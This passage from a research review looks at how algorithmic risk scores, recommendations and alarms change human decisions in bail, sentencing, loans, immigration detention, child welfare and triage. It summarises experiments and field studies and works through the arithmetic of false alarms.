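Most of this research measures how models respond to a risk that someone has already described. In medicine, the model has to judge the danger itself. A 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service for consumers, by collecting 960 of its recommendations about how urgently a patient should seek care. The service recommended more urgent care than needed in about 35% of non-urgent cases and less urgent care than needed in about half of emergencies.

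Part of this pattern follows from the scale. A wrong recommendation for the least urgent cases is always too urgent, and a wrong one for emergencies is never urgent enough. A system that tended to choose the middle of the scale would make both mistakes even without a general bias towards or away from caution.

An unnecessary appointment wastes a few hours and some money, but a delay in an emergency can be fatal. In the threshold model, a possible loss that large justifies sending a patient to hospital even when an emergency is fairly unlikely. A service that followed this rule would send many people in needlessly and miss few emergencies. ChatGPT Health missed emergencies more often than it overreacted to minor complaints, so it was not cautious enough in the most serious cases.

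## How a displayed risk score changes the weight people give to risk

In many American courts, a judge deciding whether to jail a defendant before trial sees a risk score, an algorithm's estimate of how likely that person is to miss court or be arrested again. Besides changing the judge's own estimate, the score might lead the judge to give more weight to risk and less to everything else. Supporters argue that a better estimate leads to a better decision while the judge stays free to balance public safety against the defendant's liberty, but this assumes that the score changes only the estimate.

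Starr (2014), in *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination*, tested how risk scores affect sentencing by asking 83 law students to sentence two men for stealing jewellery. Robert was a married, college-educated executive who stole from his own company's shops. William was an unemployed 21-year-old who grabbed jewellery from an open display case. About half the students also saw scores that rated Robert low risk and William moderate to high. Of the 43 students who saw no scores, 17 gave Robert the longer sentence and 13 gave it to William. Of the 40 who saw scores, 8 gave Robert the longer sentence and 23 gave it to William.

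All the students had read the same facts about the two men, so Starr took the result as a sign that scores make people care more about preventing future crime relative to other aims of punishment. But the scores could also have convinced some students that William was more dangerous than they had thought.

An experiment with real judges has the same ambiguity. In *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) gave each of 340 judges one of four versions of a drug case. The versions varied in whether the defendant was fairly poor or fairly affluent and whether the file included a risk assessment. According to the summary in Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, judges chose incarceration for 45.8% of the poor defendants without the assessment and 61.2%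 with it. For the affluent defendants, the rates were 59.5% without it and 44.4% with it.

The researchers suggest that poverty can make a crime seem more excusable but also make another crime seem more likely, and that the assessment drew the judges' attention to the risk of another crime. They add that judges may have read the same score as a sign of greater danger when the defendant was poor. The first explanation is about the weight judges gave to risk, and the second is about their estimates of it. The effect is probably larger than it would be in an ordinary case, because the researchers chose a case on the borderline between probation and prison.

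### Separating the estimate from the decision

Seeing a risk score can change people's own estimates of risk. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, had 554 people predict whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again. A high score raised people's estimates 26% more for Black defendants than for white ones.

By comparing decisions made with and without a score, researchers cannot tell whether the score changed the weight people give to risk, because a change in people's risk estimates alone could produce the same difference. Asking each person for an estimate as well as a decision could help separate the two, but it makes everyone think about risk, including the people who see no score, so it could hide the effect the researchers are looking for.

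The same two researchers, Green and Chen, avoided this problem in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021) by putting each question to a different group of people. They treat a decision as having two stages, in which a person first estimates the risk and then weighs that estimate against other considerations. Their experiment had 2,140 participants from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Of these, 1,040 considered defendants awaiting trial and 1,100 considered applications for government home-improvement loans. Caution has a downside in both settings, since detention takes away a defendant's liberty and a rejected loan denies help to people who may be unable to borrow elsewhere.

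Within each setting, half the participants saw a risk score with each case and half did not. In a separate split, three quarters of participants made decisions on 30 cases each, and the rest predicted the risk in 40 cases each. All the cases came from the same pool of 300 defendants or 300 applicants. The score was a percentage in steps of ten and did not include a recommended decision.

For each case, the researchers averaged the predictions made with a risk score separately from those made without one, with about 18 predictions in each average. They used the first average as the perceived risk for people who saw a score when deciding that case, and the second for people who did not.

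They then fitted a logistic regression, which models the odds of a decision, meaning its probability divided by the probability of the opposite decision:

log odds of a negative decision = *a* + *b₁R* + *b₂S* + *b₃*(*R* × *S*)

A negative decision means detaining the defendant or rejecting the applicant. *R* is perceived risk in units of 10 percentage points, and *S* is 1 if the participant saw a score and 0 if not. The full model also accounts for differences in how harsh participants were, differences between cases, and changes as participants worked through the task.

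*b₁* measures how strongly decisions depend on perceived risk when no score is shown. *b₂* is the effect of showing a score when perceived risk is zero, and *b₃* is the extra effect of each 10 points of perceived risk when people see a score. If a score only improves people's estimates, *b₂* and *b₃* should both be zero, because people who perceive the same risk will decide the same way with or without it. If *b₂* is positive and *b₃* is zero, showing a score leads to more negative decisions at every level of perceived risk. A positive *b₃* means that decisions depend more strongly on perceived risk when a score is shown.

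### Results for detention and loans

The scores made predictions more accurate in both settings. They also lowered average perceived risk, slightly for defendants (from 40.6% to 38.9%) and greatly for loan applicants (from 38.5% to 24.3%). The detention rate fell slightly, from 44.5% to 42.1%, but the loan rejection rate did not fall. It was 22.1% without a score and 23.1% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

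The regression coefficients were as follows, with approximate 95% intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Coefficient | Pretrial detention | Home loans |
|---|---|---|
| *b₁*, perceived risk | 0.60 (0.52 to 0.68) | 0.60 (0.50 to 0.70) |
| *b₂*, score shown | −1.14 (−1.41 to −0.87) | 0.74 (0.31 to 1.17) |
| *b₃*, interaction | 0.27 (0.21 to 0.33) | 0.05 (−0.05 to 0.15) |

In the loans setting, a *b₂* of 0.74 means that showing a score roughly doubled the odds of rejection at a given perceived risk. The interaction was too small to distinguish from zero. In the pretrial setting, the negative *b₂* and positive *b₃* mean that people who saw a score were more lenient with low-risk defendants and harsher with high-risk ones. The fitted model gives these rates:

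| Perceived risk | Detained, no score | Detained, score | Rejected, no score | Rejected, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.6% | 4.7% | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| 30% | 28.1% | 21.8% | 8.7% | 18.8% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 61.1% | 23.9% | 45.8% |
| 70% | 81.0% | 89.8% | 50.8% | 75.3% |

The perceived risk at which detention became more likely than release hardly changed, from about 46% without a score to 45% with one. For loans, rejection was more likely with a score across the whole range of perceived risk. An applicant with a perceived risk of 20% had about the same chance of rejection with a score as an applicant at 34% had without one.

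The paper's two main figures come from simulations on about 4,000 further cases in each setting. Green and Chen compared their fitted models' predictions when a score changed both estimates and decisions with the predictions when it changed only estimates.

The gap between Black and white defendants' detention rates was 5.6 percentage points when only participants' risk estimates changed, and 7.5 points when the weight they gave to risk changed too. The reported 1.9% rise in racial disparity is this increase of 1.9 percentage points, about a third of the original gap. Detention fell by 3.0 points for Black defendants and 4.9 points for white defendants. Participants saw Black defendants as riskier on average, so giving more weight to risk lowered detention less for them than for white defendants.

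For loans, the simulated rejection rate was 14.9% when the score only improved people's risk estimates, and 23.2% when it also changed the weight they gave to risk. The reported 8.3% cut in government aid is the difference between these rates, in percentage points. Compared with having no score, the rejection rate rose by only 1 percentage point.

Participants did not seem to notice any change in how they weighed risk. After the task, those who had seen scores expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who had not. The two groups gave similar answers when asked to divide 100 points among the considerations that should matter, such as equity and a borrower's likelihood of repaying.

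### Averages as a measure of perceived risk

All this depends on whether the predictors' average is a good measure of what deciders believed. There are reasons to doubt it in both settings.

In the pretrial setting, the score may simply have made people's estimates more alike. Suppose the average estimate of a defendant's risk is 60% with or without a score. Without one, individual estimates might range from 30% to 90%, and those who think he is low risk release him. When people see a score of 60%, most of their estimates are close to it, and nearly everyone detains him. Detention rises even though the average estimate and everyone's threshold stay the same. For a defendant with an average estimate of 30%, the same process would reduce detention. This would produce the pattern Green and Chen found, in which detention rose more steeply with perceived risk but the threshold was almost the same.

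Green and Chen report that predictions about a case typically had a standard deviation of about 22 points, but they do not compare the variation with and without a score. They found that showing a score made no difference to self-reported confidence, but estimates can become more alike without anyone feeling more confident. Green and Chen also argue that greater confidence would have the same practical effect as caring more about avoiding risk, because risk would still count for more in who goes to jail. That is true for the defendants, but it makes the pretrial result weak evidence that people cared more about avoiding risk.

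More similar estimates cannot explain the loans result, because rejections rose at low levels of perceived risk too. A different problem with the averages might explain it. Predictors who saw no score estimated a 38.5% chance of default on average, although only 15.3% of these applicants had defaulted. People unused to giving probabilities may say "40%" when they mean "it could happen". From seeing scores, they would learn that typical figures are lower, and they would lower their answers. Deciders never had to give a number, so their sense of how risky an applicant was might not have changed. The curve for loans shifted by about 14 points, and the average estimate fell by the same amount, as we would expect if this explanation were right.

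Green and Chen reject a similar explanation, that scores influenced predictors more than deciders. Among applicants whose perceived risk fell, almost half had a higher rejection rate when deciders saw a score, and they think it implausible that the same score lowered predictors' estimates of risk and raised those of deciders. But the design implies only about 40 decisions per applicant in each condition. With so few, about half the rejection rates would rise by chance even if scores had no effect on decisions. Predictors also had more reason to attend to the score, because they earned a bonus for accuracy and deciders did not.

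Asking decision-makers for risk estimates after their last decision would help, but it might not settle whether a displayed score changes the weight they give to risk. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) examines another online experiment, in which participants gave both probabilities and yes-or-no answers about re-arrest, and finds no fixed rule connecting the two.

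The experiment shows that better estimates don't necessarily lead to the decisions one would expect from them. It is less certain whether this happened because people gave more weight to risk.

### From online participants to officials

Green and Chen's participants were not judges or loan officers, and their answers had no consequences for real defendants or loan applicants. The researchers point out that judges and financial professionals are also susceptible to framing. However, an official's training, habits and concern for reputation could each strengthen or weaken the effect. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the research and conclude that scores have so far had at most modest effects on real pretrial and sentencing decisions.

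The experiment also showed a score either in every case or in none. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) describes models in which judges respond more to scores when they see them in a larger share of cases, and less when the scores label more people high risk. These are assumptions about judges' behavior, but if they are right, the size of the effect depends partly on the experiment's design.

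Green and Chen ran a smaller pretrial experiment in December 2019 and repeated it in May 2020 to check whether the pandemic had changed people's behaviour. Detention rates for the same 100 defendants correlated at 0.97 between the two runs, and the relation between perceived risk and decisions did not noticeably change. This makes the pretrial pattern more credible, although both runs used the same kind of proxy. Green and Chen did not repeat the loans experiment, where the apparent change in caution was larger, and no outside group seems to have repeated the full design.

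It is also unclear why the two settings gave different results. Green and Chen suggest that people already think about danger when they judge a defendant, so a score strengthens that habit, while in a decision about government aid it draws attention to a concern that was less prominent. This remains a guess because they compared only two settings.

### Numbers, flags and recommendations

A score can appear as a number, a label such as "high risk", or a recommendation. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) argues that a recommendation can change what people want as well as what they believe. The recommendation sets a default, and departing from it can have drawbacks for the decision-maker. For example, a judge who releases someone the software rated high risk may fear blame if that person commits a crime.

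Suppose the shopkeeper with the 5% threshold for buying flood barriers would face trouble and blame equivalent to losing 2,000, a fifth of the barriers' price, if she ignored official advice. If the advice is to buy barriers, her threshold falls to 4%, because buying them also avoids the trouble and blame. If the advice is not to buy, it rises to 6%. The advice can therefore make her more or less cautious without changing her estimate of the flood risk.

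Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, compared two ways of presenting an AI model's advice. They gave 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line and asked whether to send medical help or call the police. They told participants to call the police only if the patient might turn violent. Some participants saw the advice as a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help"), and others saw it as a flag for risk of violence.

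| Effect on the odds of calling the police (95% interval) | Recommendation | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, unbiased model | 2.74 (1.76 to 4.25) | 1.57 (1.04 to 2.38) |
| Clinicians, biased model | 2.82 (1.81 to 4.40) | 0.87 (0.57 to 1.33) |
| Non-experts, unbiased model | 2.87 (1.95 to 4.21) | 1.18 (0.80 to 1.73) |
| Non-experts, biased model | 3.82 (2.66 to 5.48) | 0.99 (0.69 to 1.43) |

The researchers had trained the biased model to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Participants called the police on those men more often than on others when the model gave recommendations, but not when it gave flags.

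The comparison is not quite even, because the recommendation group always saw advice, while the flag group saw nothing when the model classified a case as safe. Non-experts largely ignored the flags even when the model was unbiased, so a correct warning of violence might not have protected the people sent to help.

Changing how a risk is worded may matter less than adding a recommendation. In *Pretrial risk assessment, release recommendations, and racial bias*, Zottola, Desmarais and colleagues (2023) gave case descriptions to 246 people who work in pretrial courts. The risk appeared as a chance of success or of failure, and as a probability or a frequency. Neither choice changed participants' release recommendations overall. A high risk level did make them more likely to attach conditions to release when the person charged was white, but not when the person was Black.

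*Owning Decisions* argues that AI systems can favour some goals over others even when they only describe a situation. A pretrial risk score, for example, gives the chance of missed court dates and new arrests, but not the chance that detention will make the defendant lose a job. It also doesn't show how much a precaution would reduce those risks. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) describes a display for clinicians that recalculates a patient's risk for each treatment plan they select. This is closer to what the threshold model requires, because the value of a precaution depends on how much it reduces the risk.

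### Showing the cost of caution

Drawing attention to a danger may make people more cautious, and drawing attention to the cost of a precaution may have the opposite effect. *Slippery scales* (Aharoni, Kleider-Offutt and colleagues, 2020) tested both kinds of information in an online experiment with 234 American adults. Telling people what it costs taxpayers to imprison a juvenile offender shortened the sentences they recommended by about 28%. Telling them about the benefits to public safety made no difference, perhaps because they were already thinking about safety. That explanation would fit Green and Chen's suggestion that a reminder of risk has the most effect when people aren't already thinking about it.

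Judges responded too, but much less. *Nudges for Judges* (Aharoni, Kleider-Offutt and colleagues, 2022) asked 87 Minnesota judges to sentence a man for aggravated robbery. Half of them also read a list of likely consequences of prison, including the cost to taxpayers, the burden on his family and a higher chance of serious crime later. Those judges gave an average of 61.6 months, compared with 65.2 for the others, a difference that was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.045). The warning about later crime makes the result harder to interpret, because it gives even judges who care only about public safety a reason to shorten the sentence.

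In *Punishment as a scarce resource*, a short message about prison capacity led lay participants to change their recommendation from prison to probation for one in four defendants. The participants had already answered once, so some may have changed their answer because they thought the researchers wanted them to.

None of these three experiments included a risk score. A direct test would show some decision-makers only the score and others the score with the expected harm from detention or a refused loan, then measure perceived risk in both groups.

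## What judges, caseworkers and officials do with risk scores

Participants in Green and Chen's experiment faced no consequences for ignoring a risk score, but a judge who ignores a high score may be held accountable for it later, and judges in many states also face elections.

### Kentucky's lenient recommendation

In early 2011, Kentucky's courts used a checklist that gave each person arrested points for things such as pending charges and missed court dates. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Within a day of the arrest, a court employee phoned a judge and described the case, sometimes mentioning the risk level, and the judge set bail in a few minutes. From 8 June 2011, a state law required judges to consider the risk level and recommended that they not require money from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Judges could depart from the recommendation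 by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk".

The reform left the checklist unchanged, so researchers can study the effect of a recommendation separately from that of the estimate behind it. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) analysed about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, using high-risk defendants, for whom the law recommended nothing, as the comparison group. The share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants given bail without money rose by 15 percentage points from 31%, with no similar rise among high-risk defendants.

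Some of the rise could have come from judges who did not ask about the risk level until the law required them to. To check, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation does not. Being just on the low-risk side raised a defendant's chance of lenient bail by 7.9 percentage points before the reform and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges were already using the levels in about 80% of cases (7.9 / 9.9). After allowing for the other 20%, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone made lenient bail 30% to 40% more likely for defendants just below the high-risk cut-off.

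The most convincing result concerns people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Any judge could see that they were low risk, so the label gave judges almost no new information, yet the rate of lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points from 66%. The recommendation itself therefore made judges less cautious.

Even after the reform, judges overrode the lenient recommendation for roughly half of the defendants it covered, requiring money bail or ordering detention instead. Albright reports that they overrode it more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score.

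The reform also did little to reduce the number of people in jail. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that releases rose only slightly, and that the increase faded as judges went back to their old habits. In a brief for the American Constitution Society (2018), Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac conclude that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration. This is compatible with Albright's result, because many people who get money bail pay it and go home, so dropping the requirement frees only those who could not have paid.

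### The Dane County trial

The best way to isolate the effect of a score is to show it only in randomly chosen cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin, with the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial tool. The tool uses age and criminal history to produce scores from 1 to 6 for missing court and for committing a new crime, and a separate warning for violent crime. Court staff calculated the scores in every case but gave them to the judge, along with a bail recommendation, only when the case number ended in an even digit.

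The preliminary data cover 1,891 cases from the first 12 months of a 30-month trial. The judge released people on a signed promise to return, with no payment, in 705 of 943 cases (about 75%) without the printout and 705 of 948 cases (about 74%) with it.

An average this close to zero could hide opposite effects. Among women, release on a signature went from 79% without the printout to 84% with it, and among men from 74% to 72%, but differences of this size could easily be due to chance. In a more detailed analysis, the printout seemed to make decisions stricter mainly for men with high scores, though Imai and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive. The design may also understate the effect, because the same judges decided cases with and without the printout, and anything they learned from it about which defendants are risky could have affected their decisions in cases without it.

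A later analysis of the trial, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2025), found no sign that the printout helped the judge reserve cash bail for people who would otherwise have missed court or committed a crime. It also found that following the algorithm alone would have produced worse decisions than the judge's. Imai and colleagues had already concluded that the recommendations were probably too severe unless the county considered new crimes and missed court dates very serious, so a judge who ignored them was not necessarily making a mistake.

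### Selective use by judges

Judges differ greatly in how closely they follow risk scores. In *Judging Risk*, Brandon Garrett and John Monahan (2020) found that the use of risk assessment in Virginia sentencing varied widely, although reformers had presented the state's tool as a national model. Virginia judges overrode 57% of recommendations to divert an offender from prison or jail and 27% of recommendations against diversion, according to figures from Stevenson and Doleac.

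For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts about how they make decisions. Several trusted a score most when they had no time to read the file. One found very high and very low scores much more useful than those in the middle. Many set a score aside when it conflicted with their own view of the charge. One judge dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old caught with a tenth of a gram of crack because the score reflected an old criminal record. Esthappan later watched the same judge detain a man despite his low score because he had been carrying a high-capacity magazine.

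Judges also used scores to defend decisions in public. Esthappan found that they cited a score when it supported a punitive decision and otherwise began with a phrase like "despite the risk score". But one judge described using scores to explain to a victim who wanted the defendant locked up why the court was setting a bond instead. Judges can therefore use the same score to justify either a severe or a lenient decision. These are mostly judges' own accounts, so they are better evidence of how judges justify decisions than of what caused them.

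### When a tool stopped recommending release

Immigration officers have much less independence than judges. When US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests someone, an officer decides whether to detain or release the person, with advice from risk-assessment software. The software could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor until 5 June 2017, when ICE removed the release option and cut referrals by two-thirds. The software then recommended detention in more than 90% of cases.

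*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compared officers' decisions just before and just after their risk assessment software began recommending detention for people it would previously have recommended releasing. Releases fell by about half, from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. If officers had been using the software only as evidence, they should have begun to reject its detention recommendations much more often after the change. They rejected them only slightly more often, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who did.

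When the tool still recommended release, officers overrode that recommendation well over half the time, according to Hausman, but they almost never overrode recommendations to detain. Judges in some criminal courts do the reverse. In one court that Hausman cites, they overrode 12% of release recommendations and more than half of detention recommendations.

The 2017 update also changed the software's flight-risk scores, so Hausman cannot tell how much of the fall in releases came from the new scores and how much from the missing recommendation. Either way, ICE made its officers more cautious by changing the software, without announcing a new detention policy.

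### Child protection teams

Caseworkers who screen reports of child abuse or neglect face a similar choice. An investigation may protect a child, but it frightens a family that has done nothing wrong. In Douglas County, Colorado, teams of caseworkers meet to decide which reports to investigate. The county introduced a tool that uses 460 pieces of information about a family's history to estimate the chance that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. It converts that estimate into a score from 1 to 20.

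In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings, covering 207 reports, that the county had recorded for researchers. The county had randomly assigned some of the teams to see the risk score, which they opened only after reaching a first decision.

When a score agreed with the team's decision, the team noted it and moved on. Scores in the middle frustrated people, and one caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number". When a score disagreed with the decision, the team usually discounted it. Caseworkers said the tool gave too much weight to old history or alcohol, or that it lacked some fact in the new report. Teams discounted two scores of 19 this way and closed the cases.

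Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. In one, a team had decided not to investigate an unclear report of physical abuse but reconsidered after seeing a score of 16. In the other, a caseworker no longer felt comfortable closing a new report of sexual abuse after seeing a score of 20, and asked the colleagues handling the child's existing open case to look into it. Across the transcripts, there was no significant link between scores and decisions.

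The lack of a link between the scores and the teams' decisions is surprising, because a useful score should agree with experienced caseworkers fairly often even if they never look at it. One reason may be that the tool used past records to estimate the chance of removal within two years, while the teams considered whether the new report justified a visit. The screen also showed the chance of removal for each score, which was less than 5% for scores below 9 and 35% for a score of 20. The threshold model requires this probability, but the teams never discussed it or agreed on a level above which they would investigate.

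In the wider trial, by Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman (2025), risk scores may have made caseworkers slightly more cautious. As Eiermann and colleagues summarise the results, caseworkers with scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases and no less likely to close low-risk ones. They suggest that caseworkers may be especially worried about missing a child in danger. But an accurate score should lead to more investigations of high-risk cases anyway, so the result is weak evidence of excessive caution.

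### Catching wrong scores

A similar tool had a larger effect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which began using it in August 2016 to help staff screen calls to a child abuse hotline. The workers saw a score from 1 to 20. For the highest-risk children, the tool also displayed a "mandatory screen-in" label, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that Allegheny County investigated about 45% of child welfare reports both before and after it adopted a risk-scoring tool, probably because it was already investigating as many as it could. But the rate rose from 58% to 71% for cases that met the tool's criteria for a "mandatory" label, and fell for low-risk and moderate-risk cases. The overall rate therefore doesn't show that workers became more cautious about some children and less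 cautious about others.

For some of this period a software fault gave workers wrong scores, which let De-Arteaga and colleagues compare the scores workers saw with the ones the tool should have produced. Workers investigated 66% of all cases with the mandatory label, but only 57% of those that had received it by mistake. They were even better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases showing a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest.

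Workers could do this because they could still read a family's correct history in the county's database, even though the fault often recorded parts of it as zero in the tool's calculation. They had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed. People trained with a score from the start, or given only a summary of the case, might do worse.

Caseworkers made fewer corrections when scores were too high. Outside the top range of scores, they investigated overestimated cases about as often as correctly scored ones. Even in the top range, they still investigated 57% of the mistakenly labeled cases, although they would have visited some of those families without the label. Caseworkers may find it harder to notice that a score is too high, and they may also have less reason to look for that mistake.

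### Unequal blame

If a judge releases someone who then attacks a stranger, journalists and political opponents can trace the harm to the judge's signed order. Nobody can prove that a judge was wrong to detain someone who would have stayed out of trouble, because a person in jail has no chance to show what they would have done outside. The defendant may lose a job or a home, but journalists don't report that loss as the result of a judge's error.

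A judge who wants to avoid blame will therefore detain at a lower probability of harm than one who weighs both harms equally. Albright's model makes this precise. Let *B* be the blame a judge expects if a released defendant commits a crime, *J* the trouble the judge expects from jailing someone, and *p* the probability of the crime. If detention is certain under the harsher option, the judge chooses it when

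*p* × *B* > *J*, or equivalently *p* > *J* / *B*.

This has the same form as the decision threshold *C* / *L*, but it uses the consequences for the judge instead of the consequences for everyone affected. If *B* is 10 and *J* is 2, the judge detains anyone whose chance of committing a new crime is above 20%.

A score on file can change *B*. If a released person commits a crime, a high score is written proof that the judge was warned, which makes the release harder to defend. If a high score doubles *B* to 20, the threshold falls to 10%. A recommendation to release makes the decision easier to defend, because the judge can say it followed official advice. If the recommendation halves *B* to 5, the threshold rises to 40%.

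Albright gives an example from Milwaukee, where the district attorney faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail killed people. Critics said, in part, that the bail did not fit his risk assessment. In Douglas County, one team worried that the score would lead a supervisor to reverse its decision to close a case. An official who defers to a high score for such reasons is making what doctors call a defensive decision, which protects the official more than the person it concerns.

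### Evidence for the blame explanation

Many studies mention blame, but few test its effect. A proper test would change how much scrutiny officials face while keeping the scores and cases the same, and elections come close to doing this. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) examined bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Rates of pretrial misconduct changed little, so the extra caution seems to have done little to improve safety.

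Judges do not learn more about a defendant's risk during election season, so fear of blame is a good explanation. But the study does not measure what judges feared, and a campaign could also make them think more about crime.

An earlier study by the same three economists is harder to interpret. As Esthappan describes it, judges became harsher than the scores advised after police arrested an unrelated local defendant, out on release, for a violent crime. The news may have reminded judges of what happens to colleagues who release the wrong person, but it could also have made the next defendant seem riskier simply because a vivid example of the danger was easy to recall.

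Albright tests only whether recommendations matter solely because of the information they carry. If they did, Kentucky's should have had almost no effect, but they had a large one. Information therefore can't be the whole explanation, though the result doesn't show that blame explains the rest. Judges may have followed the recommendation because the legislature had made its wishes clear, or because agreeing took slightly less effort than giving a reason for departing from it.

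Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) studied Maryland cases in which someone had miscalculated the sentence recommended under the sentencing guidelines. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues' summary, judges in violent-offence cases tended to follow the mistaken recommendations when they were too lenient and discount them when they were too harsh. This fits the idea that official advice protects judges from blame for being lenient, but not the simpler idea that officials follow whichever advice is more severe.

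Other work assumes that blame is unequal. In Albright's model, a judge who sets money bail faces no penalty if the defendant commits a crime anyway, and in McLaughlin and Spiess's theory of recommendations, departing from advice can bring a penalty. Eiermann and colleagues offer fear of missed cases only as a possible reason for the pattern in the Colorado trial. Judges in Esthappan's interviews described this fear directly, and one spoke of not wanting to be in tomorrow's newspaper. The interviews make the assumption plausible but do not show how many decisions the fear changes.

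### What seems to decide the outcome

Scores had little effect in some of these places and a large one in others.

| Setting | What the official saw | What it took to disagree | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky bail | Risk level and, for most defendants, a lenient recommendation | A brief reason | Lenient bail up about 15 points |
| Dane County bail | Scores and a recommendation | Nothing | Almost none on average |
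| Immigration detention | A recommendation, never for release after June 2017 | A supervisor might overrule a release | Releases down by about half |
| Douglas County child welfare | A score, after a first decision | Nothing formal | Two decisions identified |
| Allegheny County child welfare | A score, with a label for the highest risks | A supervisor's approval for labelled cases | Investigations of the highest-risk cases up from 58% to 71% |

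Decisions changed more where officials had to justify disagreeing with the advice or where a superior could object. A recommendation alone did not produce a large change in Dane County. Decisions moved in the direction of the advice, towards leniency in Kentucky and towards detention at ICE. The five places also differ in their staff, laws and caseloads, so it is only a reasonable guess that this oversight caused the larger changes. A court or agency could test it by randomly varying whether officials must give a reason for disagreeing.

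When officials see a score and what else they know about the case probably also affect how they use it. Douglas County's teams saw the score after discussing a case for about ten minutes, when they had already committed to a view. Kentucky's judges heard the risk level during a short phone call. Allegheny's workers could check the tool against the family's records. An official with less time and information has fewer grounds for disagreeing with a score, whether it is right or wrong.

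The field studies give less reason than the online experiments to think that a risk score will by itself make officials more cautious. They are also better evidence of what happens in practice, because the officials were making real decisions with their usual information and under their usual pressures. But none of the studies measured how risky officials thought each person was, so they cannot directly test Green and Chen's claim that a score changes the weight people give to risk. The closest test is Kentucky's defendants with no risk factors, because the reform could hardly have changed how dangerous they seemed. Judges apparently gave risk less weight in those cases after the reform.

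## Automated alarms, false alarms and what people do after them

An alarm interrupts someone who is doing something else and calls for a quick response, whereas judges and caseworkers usually see a risk score while they are already deciding a case. Software sets off an alarm when a score reaches a cut-off. For example, a hospital's system might rate every patient from 0 to 100 and alert a nurse when a rating reaches 25. Lowering the cut-off catches more real dangers but also sets off more false alarms.

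### From a score to an alarm

Sensitivity is the share of real dangers that set off the alarm, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that do not. Suppose a system checks 10,000 cases with a base rate of 1%, so 100 are dangerous and 9,900 are harmless. With 90% sensitivity, it catches 90 of the dangers and misses 10. With 90% specificity, it flags 10% of the harmless cases, or 990 false alarms. Only 90 of the 1,080 alarms, about 8%, are right.

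For a base rate *b*, sensitivity *s* and specificity *f*, the general formula is:

share of alarms that are right = *b* × *s* / [*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × (1 − *f*)]

A better system with 99% specificity and the same sensitivity would give 99 false alarms, and about 48% of its alarms would be right. Raising the first system's cut-off would not achieve this, because the system would then miss more real dangers. If the scores of dangerous and harmless cases follow two bell curves of equal width, raising its specificity to 99% lowers its sensitivity to about 59%.

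| System, per 10,000 cases | True alarms | Missed dangers | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sensitivity, 90% specificity | 90 | 10 | 990 | 8% |
| Better system, 99% specificity | 90 | 10 | 99 | 48% |
| First system with a higher cut-off | 59 | 41 | 99 | 37% |
| First system where the base rate is 10% | 900 | 100 | 900 | 50% |

The first system raises an alarm in 10% of harmless cases, so a vendor could truthfully say that its false-alarm rate is 10%, although 92% of its alarms are false. Someone who hears "90% accurate" and takes each alarm to mean a 90% chance of danger, when the chance is about 8%, overestimates the risk about elevenfold.

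Designers still have a good reason to choose a low cut-off. If a check takes a nurse ten minutes and a missed infection can kill, an 8% chance of infection is far above the decision threshold for checking. A worse reason may be that the maker can be sued over a missed danger, while false alarms take up other people's time.

This reasoning treats each alarm separately, but false alarms can make people less likely to respond to the next one. If staff act on half of the first system's alarms, 45 of the 100 people in danger get help. If designers raised the cut-off and staff then acted on 90% of the alarms, 53 would get help, even though the system would detect far fewer of the people in danger.

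### Acting on a wrong alarm

Automation bias, or following an automated cue instead of checking for oneself, can lead to two kinds of error. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) explains that people make a commission error when they follow a wrong cue and an omission error when they overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. People are therefore too cautious when they follow a false alarm and not cautious enough when they trust a system that has missed a problem.

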